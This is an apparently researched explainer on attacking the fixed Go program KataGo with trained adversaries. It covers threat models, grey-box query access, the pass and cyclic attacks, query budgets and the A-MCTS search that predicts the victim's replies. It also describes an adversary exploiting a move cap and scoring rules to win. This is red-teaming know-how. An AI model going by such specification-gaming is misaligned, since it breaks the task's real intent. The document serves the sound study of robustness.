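# Attacking a Fixed Game-Playing AI with Query Access and Limited Compute

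## Background: game-playing programs and what a threat model must state

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of it than the opponent. Computer programs overtook the best human players in the second half of the 2010s and have pulled further ahead since. KataGo, the strongest open-source program at the time of the research described here, is far better than any professional. Yet a 2022 version of KataGo lost nearly every game to a program that researchers had trained solely to beat it, even though human amateurs beat that program without much trouble.

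In these attacks, the victim is a trained program that stays fixed while the attacker trains an adversary, a player meant to beat that one victim with legal moves. A threat model states what the attacker can see, how far each side can look ahead, and how much computing goes into the training. These conditions determine what a win for the adversary proves.

### Games, best responses and exploitability

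The formal setting is a two-player Markov game, which *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) defines as M = (S, (A_α, A_ν), T, (R_α, R_ν)). S is the set of states, A_α and A_ν are the actions open to the adversary and the victim, T gives the probabilities of the next state once both have acted, and R_α and R_ν are their rewards. In Go, a state is the board plus any history needed to apply the rules against repetition. The actions are placing a stone and passing, only one player has a real choice on each turn, and the reward comes at the end. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. A policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. A Go program together with its search settings is a policy.

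Count a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, and let u(α, ν) be the adversary's average score when it plays policy α against victim ν. The best response to ν is the policy that makes this score as large as possible. The minimax value v* is the score a player can guarantee against the best possible opponent. It equals 1/2 in any symmetrical game, and in Go if the players draw lots for the colours. Exploitability is the gap between the two:

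exploitability(ν) = max over α of u(α, ν) − v*

In rock-paper-scissors, constant paper scores 1 against a player who always picks rock, so that player's exploitability is 1/2, the maximum. If the player instead picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, constant paper is still the best response. It earns 1/2 from the rocks, 1/8 from the ties and nothing from the scissors, for a total of 5/8, so the player's exploitability is 5/8 - 1/2 = 1/8. Only a player who picks each sign a third of the time has exploitability 0. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability*, this player only ties on average with constant rock, so an unexploitable policy can still fail to exploit an opponent's obvious weakness.

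Exploitability is an odd measure in Go, a game with no hidden information or chance. White usually receives a half-integer number of compensation points for moving second, which rules out draws, so perfect play wins for one of the two colours. Consider a victim that always gives the same answer to the same position. It always loses to a best response when it holds the losing colour. When it holds the winning colour, the best response wins every game if any sequence of moves beats the victim, and loses every game otherwise. The victim's exploitability is therefore either 1/2 or 0, and a victim with one obscure weakness scores the same as one that resigns on its first move. Timbers and colleagues make the same point about chess, and suggest looking instead at how hard the exploit is to learn, for example by how much training it takes. Later work on KataGo turned that suggestion into a measure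 of robustness.

Nobody can compute the exact best response in Go, because the calculation has to traverse the whole game tree. That is barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with roughly 10^14 decision points, and Go has about 10^172 states. Attackers train an adversary instead. Because the victim is fixed, its replies are part of the environment, and the attacker faces a single-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) can work on.

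The trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response does at least as well as any particular opponent. If the adversary wins a share w of its games, with colours assigned at random, exploitability is at least w − 1/2. A 97% win rate would therefore prove that exploitability is at least 0.47, where the maximum is 0.5. A low win rate proves almost nothing, because a better adversary may exist.

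Games where the true figure is known show how loose the bound can be. In Leduc poker, a toy game, the learned response of Timbers and colleagues recovered 86% to 99.6% of the exact figure against a random player, depending on whether it stored its estimates in a neural network or a table. In a much larger poker game, it recovered only 69% against a player who always calls. Their chess experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that a failed attack shows robustness. The method beat an AlphaZero-style program after 50,000 steps of the program's training but not after 100,000 or more. They think the adversary never happened to win a first game and so had no signal to learn from, which would make the failure at least as much a result of the attack's limits as of the chess program's strength.

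### How KataGo chooses its moves

Wu (2019) introduced KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, following the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. KataGo's neural network takes in the position, the recent moves and the rules in force. Two of its outputs guide play. The policy network gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value network estimates the chance of winning. These are two "heads" on one shared network, but it is convenient to treat them as separate networks. KataGo can play from the policy network alone, without lookahead, and in 2022 that was already enough to reach the level of a top-100 European player.

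Normally it looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search. The program starts from the current position and grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. For each addition it walks down from the top of the tree, and at every position it moves to the child c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of all positions examined so far below c, from the point of view of the player to move. P(c) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(c) is the number of earlier walks through c, and ΣN is the sum of these counts over all the alternatives. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it, and updates the averages along the path. One such step is called a visit and takes about one network evaluation. Once the program has used its allotted visits, it chooses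 among the moves at the top of the tree in proportion to how often it visited them, usually with a setting that strongly favours the most visited.

The first term of the formula favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. After 100 walks, an untried move with a policy probability of 0.2 receives a bonus of 2.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 receives 0.011. Search therefore corrects the network's mistakes mainly along lines to which the network already gives some weight, which helps explain how such programs fail. The value network evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree, so an error in its evaluations that persists for many moves can survive a deep search. With infinite search the program would play perfectly, but no real compute budget comes close to that.

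KataGo trains by playing against itself, starting from random moves. After each game, training adjusts the policy network towards the distribution of search visits and the value network towards the actual result. Search plays better than the raw policy network, so copying it improves the network, and the improved network makes the next search better. Wu's first main run repeated this loop over 4.2 million games. Two refinements reduced the computing needed. KataGo searches deeply on only a quarter of the turns and records only those turns for training, so it finishes more games with the same computing. The network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, which gives far more information than a single win or loss per game.

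A program can still have weaknesses after millions of games of self-play, although idealised versions of self-play converge to an unexploitable policy. Both players are the same program, so if neither copy steers towards some kind of position, that position hardly appears in the training data and training doesn't correct the program's errors there.

### What a threat model states

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is mainly about image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err. It argues that a claim of robustness cannot be tested unless these assumptions are written down. Without them, someone defending the claim can dismiss any successful attack as unfair, or a critic can trivially refute it by imagining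 an attacker who flips bits in the network's weights.

They also explain why testing with an attacker is useful even when no one is expected to attack the system. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone deliberately searching for it might find it quickly.

For images, threat models usually limit the attacker's capability by requiring the altered picture x' to stay within a small distance ε of the original x. Go needs no such limit because the rules already restrict the adversary to placing a stone or passing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) defines the adversary's goal as winning by standard play. It assumes grey-box access, which means that the attacker can run the victim's network on any input but cannot see its weights. This falls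 between white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the whole model, and strict black-box access. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attackers, since a system that survives those should survive weaker ones too. By the same logic, an attack that succeeds with less access is a stronger result.

A threat model should also include compute among the attacker's capabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort alongside knowledge and constraints. Compute is especially important in Go because anyone with enough of it could beat KataGo by training a better player. The Go papers therefore report both the search each side uses per move and the compute used to train the adversary.

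The meaning of an attack's success rate depends on the threat model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about attacks on robots, and Go also illustrates it. Lan and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding two well-chosen moves to a board could make KataGo play badly at low search budgets. Wang and colleagues object that the altered move history implies that KataGo chose a poor move on the previous turn. An attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves could simply make it resign. Both this attack and one limited to the adversary's own legal moves find real errors in the network, but only the second shows that an opponent could cause such errors in a game.

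### The two attacks on the board

Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries that win in different ways. The pass adversary depends on how computer Go is scored. A game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard for programs, a player owns the points its stones occupy, plus any empty region that touches only its own stones. The players do not discuss which stones are doomed, although the version used in these matches removes stones inside provably safe enemy groups.

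The adversary claims one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, which it lets KataGo take. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but its value network rates the game as won, and KataGo passes before removing them. The adversary then passes too. The adversary's corner counts in full, but KataGo's much larger area counts for neither side because it touches stones of both colours. The researchers' project page *Pass attack* shows this in sample games.

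Human players would agree that the weak stones were dead and award the game to KataGo, so some Go players objected that the exploit was not real. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it was trained and configured to use. This answers the objection, but the weakness is still shallow, because a little search nearly removes it, as does a hard-coded ban on passing while the outcome could still change. The researchers added the ban, trained again, and got the cyclic adversary.

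This second attack would work under any rules, because it ends in a capture. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere instead of preventing this. Finally, the adversary captures the entire ring, which is usually big enough to decide the game. The project page *Cyclic attack* includes six sample games against KataGo without search, which the adversary won by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

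An expert on the team analyzed one game in detail. The adversary began the inside group around move 20, started the encirclement at move 74, and made escape impossible at move 189. Until then, KataGo had simple ways to save the ring, which someone with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo's value network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and this estimate often drops sharply only a move before the capture.

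The ring shape itself seems to matter. Wang and colleagues took positions containing a ring and broke it by swapping the colour of one or two stones, without changing which groups were alive or what the best next move was. Many KataGo networks evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. Wu suggests that networks of this kind are poor at evaluating groups that loop back on themselves, which rarely arise in ordinary play.

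### From simulated robots to KataGo

Attacks on programs through an opponent's ordinary actions predate the work on Go. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots. In one game, where a blocker must keep a runner from a finishing line, their adversary never stood up and still won 86% of the time, against 47% for a normal blocker. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. Timbers and colleagues added tree search that queries the opponent's policy, and beat their own replica of AlphaZero at Go through a scoring flaw much like the one behind the pass attack. Wang and colleagues combined the threat model from the robot experiments with AlphaZero-style training and attacked KataGo at search budgets that put it well above human strength. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) kept that threat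 model and tested three defences: training on hand-picked ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network, the vision transformer. Newly trained adversaries beat the first two, mostly with variants of the ring, though one found a "gift attack" in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rule against repeating a position prevents it from capturing one back. Cyclic attacks also beat the transformer, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself the likely cause of the vulnerability.

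## What the attacker may see and ask

The attacker's one real advantage over an ordinary opponent of KataGo is grey-box access, which lets it run the victim's network on any position without seeing the network's weights (the numbers adjusted during training).

### What goes in, what comes out and what stays hidden

The two Go papers describe this access slightly differently. Wang and colleagues let the attacker run the victim's neural network, while Tseng and colleagues mention only its policy network and add that the attacker cannot take gradients through the victim. A gradient shows how a small change to each input or weight would alter the output, and attacks on image classifiers often use it to find changes that cause errors. Computing it exactly requires the weights, which are already hidden from the attacker, so the added condition is not a further restriction.

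The attacker can make up the entire input, including the recent moves and the rules in force. The victim returns its policy network's move probabilities and, under Wang and colleagues' wording, its value network's estimate of its winning chances. The usual attack needs only the move probabilities, because the adversary has its own network for judging positions. An attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's whole tree search also needs the value estimate, because the search relies on both outputs.

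The attacker also has resources that the threat model doesn't list. KataGo's code is public, including the design of its network and search, and Wang and colleagues built their adversary on it. KataGo's developers also publish networks from its entire training history. The adversary trained first against early, weak networks, then against progressively stronger ones up to the 2022 victim. An attacker facing a program with no published history would not have these weaker opponents to train against. Tseng and colleagues partly tested how much this matters when they attacked the victim produced by nine rounds of adversarial training. One new adversary had no access to the eight intermediate victims and still won 81% of its games against the final one at 512 visits per move. However, it started from an earlier adversary that had itself trained against KataGo's old networks.

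Since the victim's weights are off limits, the adversary starts from random weights rather than as a copy of the victim. Wang and colleagues relaxed this rule in a side experiment and started an adversary from an early KataGo network. It found a different weakness, caused by a patch they had added to stop KataGo from passing prematurely. In a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, passing can be the right choice. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it moved and lost the stones. The same adversary lost to KataGo without the patch.

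They also looked inside the victim's network, but only to explain the attack, not to train the adversary. They compared the network's internal activity on a position with a ring and on the same position with the ring broken. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25 but differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the attacker gets | What this makes possible |
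|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, gradients and internal activity | Starting from a copy of the victim, or following gradients |
| Grey-box | Outputs for any position | Predicting replies in positions that have not arisen |
| Moves only | The moves the victim plays in games | Learning by trial and error, or training an imitation of the victim |
| None before the match | Nothing about this victim | Reusing an attack on a similar program |

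Gleave and colleagues gave the attacker unlimited access to actions sampled from the victim's policy, but no access to its weights or activations. Their training method used only the actions the victim took in games against the adversary. The attack beat most of their simulated robots after 20 million time steps of training, less than 3% of the victims' own training. Attacks of this kind therefore do not always need grey-box access, although those victims were far weaker at their games than KataGo is at Go.

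The names of these levels are not standard. "Black-box" can describe an attacker who may query the victim freely or one who may not query it at all. Research on image classifiers often calls an attack black-box even if the attacker can submit any image and read a score for each class, which the Go papers would call grey-box. In reinforcement learning, the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) counts methods as black-box if they need only the model's output for a given input. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term for a policy whose attacker can read a numerical score for every action and train an imitation on those scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), a black-box attacker has the simulator in which the victim trained but no access to the victim's network.

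*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, separates what attackers know from what they can do. Vassilev's slides on the taxonomy list query access as a capability, along with control over the training data, the model or the source code, while "grey-box" and "black-box" describe knowledge. A grey-box attacker has incomplete knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, according to SC Magazine's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, a summary of an earlier edition. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may still be able to query it.

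The attack on KataGo is grey-box under both the Go papers' definition and the NIST scheme, since the attacker knows the network's design and can query it. If the program were closed, an attacker who could run its network on any position without knowing how it was built would be grey-box by the Go papers' definition but black-box in the NIST scheme. It is therefore safer to list the permitted queries than to rely on the label.

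### Testing positions that have not arisen

Playing games against the victim shows how it replies in the positions that those games reach. Arbitrary inputs also show how it would reply elsewhere. One exchange of moves in Go has two steps:

s′ = T(s, a)

s″ = T(s′, b), where b is drawn from π(s′)

Here s is the current position, a is the adversary's move, b is the victim's reply and π is the victim's policy. T applies a move to a position according to the rules. Anyone who knows Go can work out s′, but working out s″ also requires knowing how the victim would reply. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker without this knowledge can't predict how the environment will respond, even if the rules are known, and so has to learn by trial and error.

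With grey-box access, the attacker can compute both steps and repeat them as often as needed. Suppose the adversary is deciding whether to start surrounding a ring now or to strengthen its own stones first. In a game it can try only one, but with queries it can play out both for many moves, using replies to which the victim's network assigns high probability, and then choose the line in which the victim ignores the threat. A-MCTS, the tree search that Wang and colleagues designed for the adversary, automates this.

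These predictions are exact only if the victim plays straight from its policy network. A victim that searches may choose a different move from the one its network rates highest. The attacker can reproduce that search, since the algorithm is public and the attacker can query the network on any position, but each predicted reply then requires as many evaluations as the victim uses for a move. Even a perfect reproduction may pick a different move from the victim's, because KataGo's search is partly random.

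### Whether real attackers have this access

Anyone can download KataGo's weights, so Wang and colleagues chose to limit themselves to grey-box access. They note that the public weights also allow human players to mount white-box attacks on KataGo. The grey-box restriction makes the result more general, because an attacker could use the same method on a program that hides its weights but lets people run it.

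They argue that grey-box access arises whenever an attacker can run a copy of the victim, for example after buying a commercial program. This is plausible for Go because many players already use KataGo for analysis. They set up a position and read the program's evaluation and suggested moves. These are essentially the queries the attack needs.

The assumption gives the attacker too much access if the victim runs on a company's server and only plays games. The attacker couldn't set up positions and would see only the chosen move, not a probability for each move. The operator could also limit the number of games. Seeing only one move is the smaller problem, because A-MCTS samples a single move from the victim's probabilities each time its search passes through a position where the victim is to move. An interface that returned one move sampled this way for any position would be enough, though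 the attacker would have to query it again on each return to a position instead of reusing stored probabilities. Being unable to set up positions is much more serious because it rules out this kind of search.

### How many queries the attack makes

Neither threat model caps the number of queries. A rough count for the cyclic adversary follows from the published training settings. This is arithmetic, not a figure that Wang and colleagues report:

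- The adversary trained on 1.01 million games.
- A game on a full-sized board lasts perhaps 300 moves, of which the adversary makes about 150.
- The adversary spends 600 visits on each of its moves. In about half of the positions that these visits add, it is the victim's turn, so the search needs about 300 evaluations by the victim's network.

Multiplying these gives 1.01 × 10^6 × 150 × 300 ≈ 4.5 × 10^10 queries. The true number is probably somewhat lower. Only 35% of the training games used a 19-by-19 board, and the rest used boards as small as 7 by 7. If game length is proportional to board area, the average falls to about 110 adversary moves and the total to 3.3 × 10^10. KataGo also stores evaluations and reuses them when a position comes up again. Its creator, David Wu, told the researchers that this typically saves 20% to 50% of the computation in a search, which could bring the total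 down to about 2 × 10^10. The pass adversary trained on only 91,800 games, so the first calculation gives about 4 × 10^9 queries.

On the attacker's own hardware, these queries are part of the compute used for training, but on someone else's server they would be hard to hide. At a thousand queries per second, 50 billion would take about 19 months.

The count leaves out the evaluations that the victim uses to choose its own moves. By the end of the cyclic adversary's training, the victim was using 131,072 visits per move, more than 400 times the adversary's 300 queries about hypothetical positions. A cap on queries alone would therefore miss most of the compute that the attacker uses to run the victim at that stage.

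### What works with less access

Wang and colleagues also tried their cyclic adversary on two programs it had never played, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They gave Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000, and turned off resignation for both. At these settings, each program won most of its games against the 2022 victim with 128 visits, a level the researchers estimate is already superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

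These samples are small, and by the standard binomial calculation the results are compatible with true win rates of about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players would almost never win such games, so any wins suggest that these programs share KataGo's weakness. But a 6% win rate is too low for an attacker who needs to win reliably. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies while a different program was making the moves.

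Humans have had much more success with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the cyclic attack without a computer's help. On KGS, a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest bot available there at the time. He also won games after giving the bot 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with a nine-stone advantage would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time.

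Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. In the published game against KataGo, he had set up the small inside group by move 36 and enclosed the ring around it by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also carry out the later attacks, which beat versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions.

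The win rate above 90% comes from only fifteen games. They were played against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo, so the result doesn't show how well the attack works on unrelated programs. The wins against Leela Zero and the other programs are better evidence for that, but they come without a comparable win rate. People probably do better than the trained adversary on unfamiliar programs because they understand the plan and can adapt to the program's replies.

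During these games, the human attackers had no access to the victim's network and saw only its moves, but the idea for the attack came from an adversary that had made billions of queries to KataGo. Access to one open program was enough to produce an attack that people could use against closed ones such as FineArt. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited either weakness before their work. That doesn't prove that watching moves is insufficient to find them, since few people were probably looking for a way to beat KataGo with bad Go.

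When the victim uses little or no search, some attacks need no queries, no learning and very little skill. Wang and colleagues wrote simple scripts inspired by the trained adversary's behaviour. One plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against the 2022 victim when the victim used no search. Most of the scripts' wins came from White's compensation points, and none of the scripts worked well once the victim had at least four visits per move. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to the edge script and to a script that played random moves anywhere on the board.

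An attacker who sees only moves can also try to build a substitute for the victim's network. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) does this with simulated robots. It trains an imitator to copy the victim from recorded games while also training an adversary, which receives the current state and the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to make the adversary's task harder, which is meant to compensate for having few recordings early in training.

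In a sumo game between humanoid robots, the basic version won 73% of its games, compared with 22% for the method of Gleave and colleagues and 36% for a later method. When Bui and colleagues hid the victim from the adversary but let it keep the imitator's predictions, the basic version still won 69%, while the two older methods fell to 0% and 1%. The predictions evidently gave the adversary much of the information it needed.

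The new method did not have this advantage in every game. In a sumo game with four-legged robots, it won only 2% to 3% of matches and mostly drew, while a normal opponent won 39%. The comparison with earlier work is uncertain. In the game where a blocker must stop a runner, Bui and colleagues report a 56% win rate for the older method, although Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for their best adversary.

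An imitator learns only from positions that occur in play, and those change as the adversary changes. Bui and colleagues prove that if an imitator trains with one adversary and then faces another, the shortfall in its training objective is at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the largest KL divergence between the two adversaries' policies in any state. The imitation therefore stabilizes as the adversary does. But the constant contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. For γ = 0.99, this factor is 10,000, so the bound offers little practical assurance unless the two adversaries are almost identical.

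Wang and colleagues considered the same approach for Go. If a predictor with random initial weights learned to predict the victim's moves, the attack would need no queries to the victim's network. They expected training it to take far more data than the tens of millions of time steps that Bui and colleagues used. At an estimated 110 to 150 moves per player in each game, their own training games contained over 100 million victim moves, so the attack itself would supply a lot of data. It is not known whether this would be enough, or whether the predictions would remain accurate when the search explores positions that no game has reached.

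### Attackers with other powers

Two attackers who know the same things about a victim may be able to do very different things to it. Gleave and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where an attacker can place orders that show up in another program's data feed but cannot change what that program sees of other people's orders. The adversaries in Go are similarly limited, since they affect the victim only through their own moves.

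Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, gave their attacker the power to alter the position. Like the grey-box attacker, theirs used no gradients and relied on the outputs of Go programs. In the stronger form of the attack, it added one black and one white stone to a position from a real game. Both stones had to be meaningless, which they defined as

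|V(s) − V(F(s, a))| ≤ η

Here V is the winning chance that a strong program estimates with 800 simulations, and F(s, a) is the position after the extra stone a, with the same player still to move. The threshold η limits how much the stone may change the estimate. An attack succeeded if KataGo chose a sound move in the original position and a losing one in the altered position. With 50 simulations per move, this happened in 58% of the tested games. Amateur players agreed that 90% of the examples they checked were obvious mistakes.

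One of the two added stones belongs to KataGo, so the attacker has in effect chosen a move for it. Wang and colleagues object to giving the attacker this power because the attacker could also use it to make the victim resign. Forcing a resignation would work as well against a perfect player as against a beginner, so we would learn nothing about the victim from a 100% win rate.

Lan and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only harmless stones and counting blunders instead of wins, so their 58% can't be compared with an adversary's win rate. They share the Go players' objection that the pass attack depends on the scoring rules, but that objection doesn't apply to the cyclic attack.

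In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) instead trained attackers to remove some of a victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. The attacker must leave at least one action, but leaving only one dictates the move. Kujur calls this level of control "intentionally strong" and suggests that it fits cases where a platform or operating system decides what a program may do. Unlike KataGo, the victims kept learning during the attack.

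Any player does worse with fewer options, so Kujur compared the learned attack with removing options at random. In the largest of the poker games, the victim lost an average of 0.09 per hand without interference, 0.63 with random removal and 3.00 with learned removal. In a smaller game, Kujur also varied what the attacker could see. The victim lost 2.30 per hand when the attacker knew its private card, 1.71 when the attacker saw only public information, and 0.98 with random removal. Most of the learned attack's extra damage over random removal therefore did not depend on seeing the private card.

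*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method in which the attacker chooses the starting situation. Samvelyan applied it to TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. MADRID sorts situations by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in, makes small changes to stored situations, and keeps those in which TiZero does worst compared with a reference player. Without the comparison, an attacker could pick a situation that no team could save. One failure it found involved the offside rule.

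The work on KataGo also began with a chosen position. Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, constructed a board state that KataGo handled badly, which inspired the team to pursue the project. Such a position shows that the network makes a mistake, but KataGo's moves might always prevent it from arising in a game. The trained adversaries start from an empty board and have to reach positions that KataGo handles badly while it plays against them.

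## How the queries are used to train an adversary

Predicting the victim's replies helps the adversary only if it can tell which positions to aim for, and it has to learn this from scratch. Wang and colleagues train it much as KataGo trains itself, with two changes. The adversary plays against the frozen victim instead of a copy of itself, and its tree search uses the victim's network instead of its own network to predict the opponent's moves.

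### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues call training on such games victim-play. It repeats four steps:

1. The adversary and the victim play a batch of games. The adversary searches with 600 visits on each of its moves.
2. For every position in which it was the adversary's turn, the attacker stores the position, the way the search divided its visits among the possible moves, and the result of the game.
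3. The adversary's policy and value networks train on this data in the same way as KataGo's.
4. The updated adversary plays the next batch. The victim's weights stay the same.

The attacker discards the victim's turns because training on them would teach the adversary to imitate the victim. Each game therefore yields about half as many training positions as a self-play game. The attack also omits the parts of KataGo's training that make KataGo useful for teaching people, such as handicap games, and it does not use KataGo's method of searching deeply on only some turns.

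The adversary's network is small, with 6 blocks (groups of layers) and 96 channels (the values a layer computes for each point on the board). It has about 1.0 million parameters, compared with 46.6 million for the 2022 victim. The cyclic adversary trained for 545 million steps, at about four steps per stored position, or roughly 136 million positions.

Training rewards whatever counts as a win in these games, which is not always what the attacker wants. Tseng and colleagues had this problem with the adversary that later found the gift attack. They had capped full-sized games at 900 moves and scored unfinished games on the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong many games to the cap with long ko fights, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone. This let it win games that it might have lost if play had continued. Counting capped games as losses cut their share from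 59% to 22%. Capped games disappeared only when the researchers penalized them more heavily than the worst ordinary defeat.

The victim also has to play the same way in training as in the match. Tseng and colleagues at first used KataGo's self-play settings, which make it choose weaker moves than its match settings do. Their adversaries then won more often in training than in evaluation, so the researchers moved the victim's training settings closer to its match settings.

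### Starting from random weights

With grey-box access, the attacker can't start training from a copy of the victim. Wang and colleagues add that starting from random weights encourages the adversary to explore and find weaknesses, whereas a copy might just become a slightly better Go player.

A random network, however, loses almost every game to KataGo. If every game ends in a loss, the adversary can't learn from the results which of its moves were better than others. KataGo's additional training targets, the final score and the ownership of each point, help because the network can learn them even from lost games. The adversary also begins training against much weaker victims.

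Tseng and colleagues later started an adversary from the 2022 victim's weights, which the grey-box rule forbids. Its win rate in training stayed flat for 50 million steps. That is less than a tenth as long as the cyclic adversary trained, and they can't rule out that it would have improved with more training. But their other adversaries had made clear progress by that point. One plausible explanation is that the copy shares the victim's blind spots. If its value network also rates a surrounded ring as safe, its search is unlikely to favor moves that surround one. This single run is weak evidence that starting from the victim is a bad idea in general, but it suggests that the grey-box rule hinders the attacker less than one might expect.

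An attacker can start training from an earlier adversary, having trained that network and kept its weights. Tseng and colleagues started all their attacks this way. They copied the earlier adversary's stored games as well as its weights to avoid overfitting. KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent data that is small at first, and a network can overfit to so few positions.

### Tree search with the victim's replies

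On the opponent's turns, ordinary tree search uses the player's own network and favours the replies that are worst for the player. This is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent is the same program. Against a victim that ignores threats, the search would wrongly discard the attack because it assumes a good defence. Wang and colleagues' adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS) therefore treats the two players' turns differently.

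When it is the adversary's turn at position x, the search uses nearly the same formula as KataGo's and moves to the position c with the highest value of

V(c) + α × P(c) × √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

P(c) comes from the adversary's own policy network, and the constant α sets how much the search explores. S(c), the size of the subtree rooted at c, replaces the visit count, and V(c) is again the average evaluation of the positions in that subtree. A move the search has not tried yet has no average, so the formula uses the average at x minus a penalty that grows with the total probability of the moves already tried.

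When it is the victim's turn, the search uses no such formula. It draws a reply at random from the victim's policy network:

next position ~ π_victim(x)

S and V do not treat all positions equally. Each position has a weight w:

- w = 1 if it is the adversary's turn
- w = 1 if the game is over and the next turn would have been the victim's
- w = 0 if it is the victim's turn and the game continues

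S(c) is the sum of these weights, and V(c) is the weighted average. As a result, the adversary's value network never has to evaluate positions where the victim moves next, which are missing from its training data. Finished games are still included, with the actual result as their value. The pass attack depends on this because it ends with the adversary's pass.

After the last visit, the adversary chooses its move as KataGo does, with S in place of the number of visits.

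#### One playout on a small tree

Suppose the adversary has three possible moves and has already looked at a few replies to each. The numbers are invented, and α is 1. The tree contains five positions of weight 1, including the current position, so √(S(x) − 1) = √4 = 2.

| Move | P | S | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strengthen its own stones | 0.3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.70 |
| B: threaten the ring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.80 |
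| C: play in a corner | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.40 |

The search follows B. The tree so far contains only one reply to B, in which the victim defends the ring and the adversary's chance of winning is 0.30. The search now queries the victim's policy network, which gives a probability of 0.2 to defending and 0.8 to playing elsewhere. It samples a reply from these probabilities, and the victim plays elsewhere. The resulting position is not in the tree, so the search adds it, and the adversary's value network rates it at 0.90.

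The new position has weight 1, so S for move B rises from 1 to 2 and V becomes (0.30 + 0.90)/2 = 0.60. At the next playout, √(S(x) − 1) is √5, and the scores are about 0.72 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.42 for C, so the search follows B again.

If the two positions after B keep these values, the average for B approaches 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78 over many playouts, so the adversary threatens the ring. Ordinary search would concentrate on the defence because it is the victim's best reply. The average for B would then fall towards 0.30, and A would look better at 0.50. The searches recommend different moves because only A-MCTS accounts for how rarely this victim defends.

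### How accurately to predict the victim

The version just described, A-MCTS-S, predicts the victim's move as if the victim didn't search. Wang and colleagues also tested two versions that are more accurate, S++ and R, and proposed a fourth, VM.

| Version | How it predicts a reply | Cost of each prediction | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Samples from the victim's policy network | One evaluation | Grey-box |
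| S++ | Averages the policy over rotations and reflections of the board, then samples | Up to eight evaluations | Grey-box |
| R | Runs the victim's tree search | As many evaluations as the victim uses visits | Grey-box, plus the victim's search algorithm and settings |
| VM | Samples from a separate network trained on the victim's moves | One evaluation, plus the cost of training that network | White-box if the network starts from the victim's weights |

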